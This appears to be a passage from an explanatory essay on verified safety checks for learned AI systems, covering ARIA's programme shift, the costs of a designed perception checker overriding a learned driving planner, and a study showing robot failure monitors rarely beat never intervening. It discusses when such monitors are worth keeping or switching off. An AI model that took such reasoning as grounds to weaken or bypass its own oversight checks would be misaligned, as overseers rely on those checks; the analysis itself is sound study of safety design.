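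ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment, although existing projects will finish. The change moves the main demonstrations to a field where a verifier can read the relevant state exactly. It doesn't show that proofs about physical systems had failed, because ARIA's stated reasons were urgency and the pace of AI progress.

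### When the channels disagree

Many of the car designs keep a designed perception channel to check a learned planner. This check is useful only if the system responds sensibly when the two conflict. It guarantees nothing if the planner always overrides it. If the checker always overrides the planner, the guarantee is only as good as the checker's perception, and false alarms can cause crashes.

Suppose a learned driver would cause one crash in 100,000 hours, and a checker prevents every such crash. The checker also brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 hours, and one in 200 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision. Over 100,000 hours, it prevents one crash and causes half a crash on average. If all crashes are equally serious, the checker is worth having.

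If the learned driver becomes ten times safer and the checker stays the same, the checker prevents a tenth of a crash per 100,000 hours and still causes half of one. A company that looked only at crash rates would be right to switch the checker off, even though it would lose the proof. Rear-end collisions are usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian, which favours the checker, but its net benefit still shrinks as the driver improves. A designed channel therefore has to improve along with the planner, which is difficult if it must also stay simple enough to verify.

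*RESCUE* (2026) found a related problem with monitors for robots. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests of how well and how early they predicted failure. But when the evaluation also penalized stopping and restarting the robot, in 15 comparisons none did better than never intervening, and only five did better than alarms at random times. The results show that predicting failures well isn't enough to make an intervention worthwhile. They don't show that monitors in cars are useless, because a car crash is much worse than a failed robot task.

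A milder response partly avoids this problem. When radar reports an obstacle that the planner seems to ignore, the car could slow down gently while it collects more data, and brake hard only if the radar reading persists. This works when there is time, but if a child runs out from between parked cars, the system has to decide immediately which channel to trust.

At Waymo and General Motors, the two channels can also agree when both are wrong, because an encoder error can affect both. A separate sensor with simple processing is more likely to reveal such an error, but it recognises fewer kinds of hazard.

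Most of the companies described here are already moving away from designed perception as the planner's only source of information. It may last as a check on learned systems for as long as its interventions prevent more harm than they cause, or as long as regulators and customers insist on it. It is most likely to last where the necessary measurement is simple, as in a factory scanner, a radar brake or a program that controls access to files. A better learned system doesn't weaken the proof in these cases, because the proof doesn't depend on what the learned system perceives.
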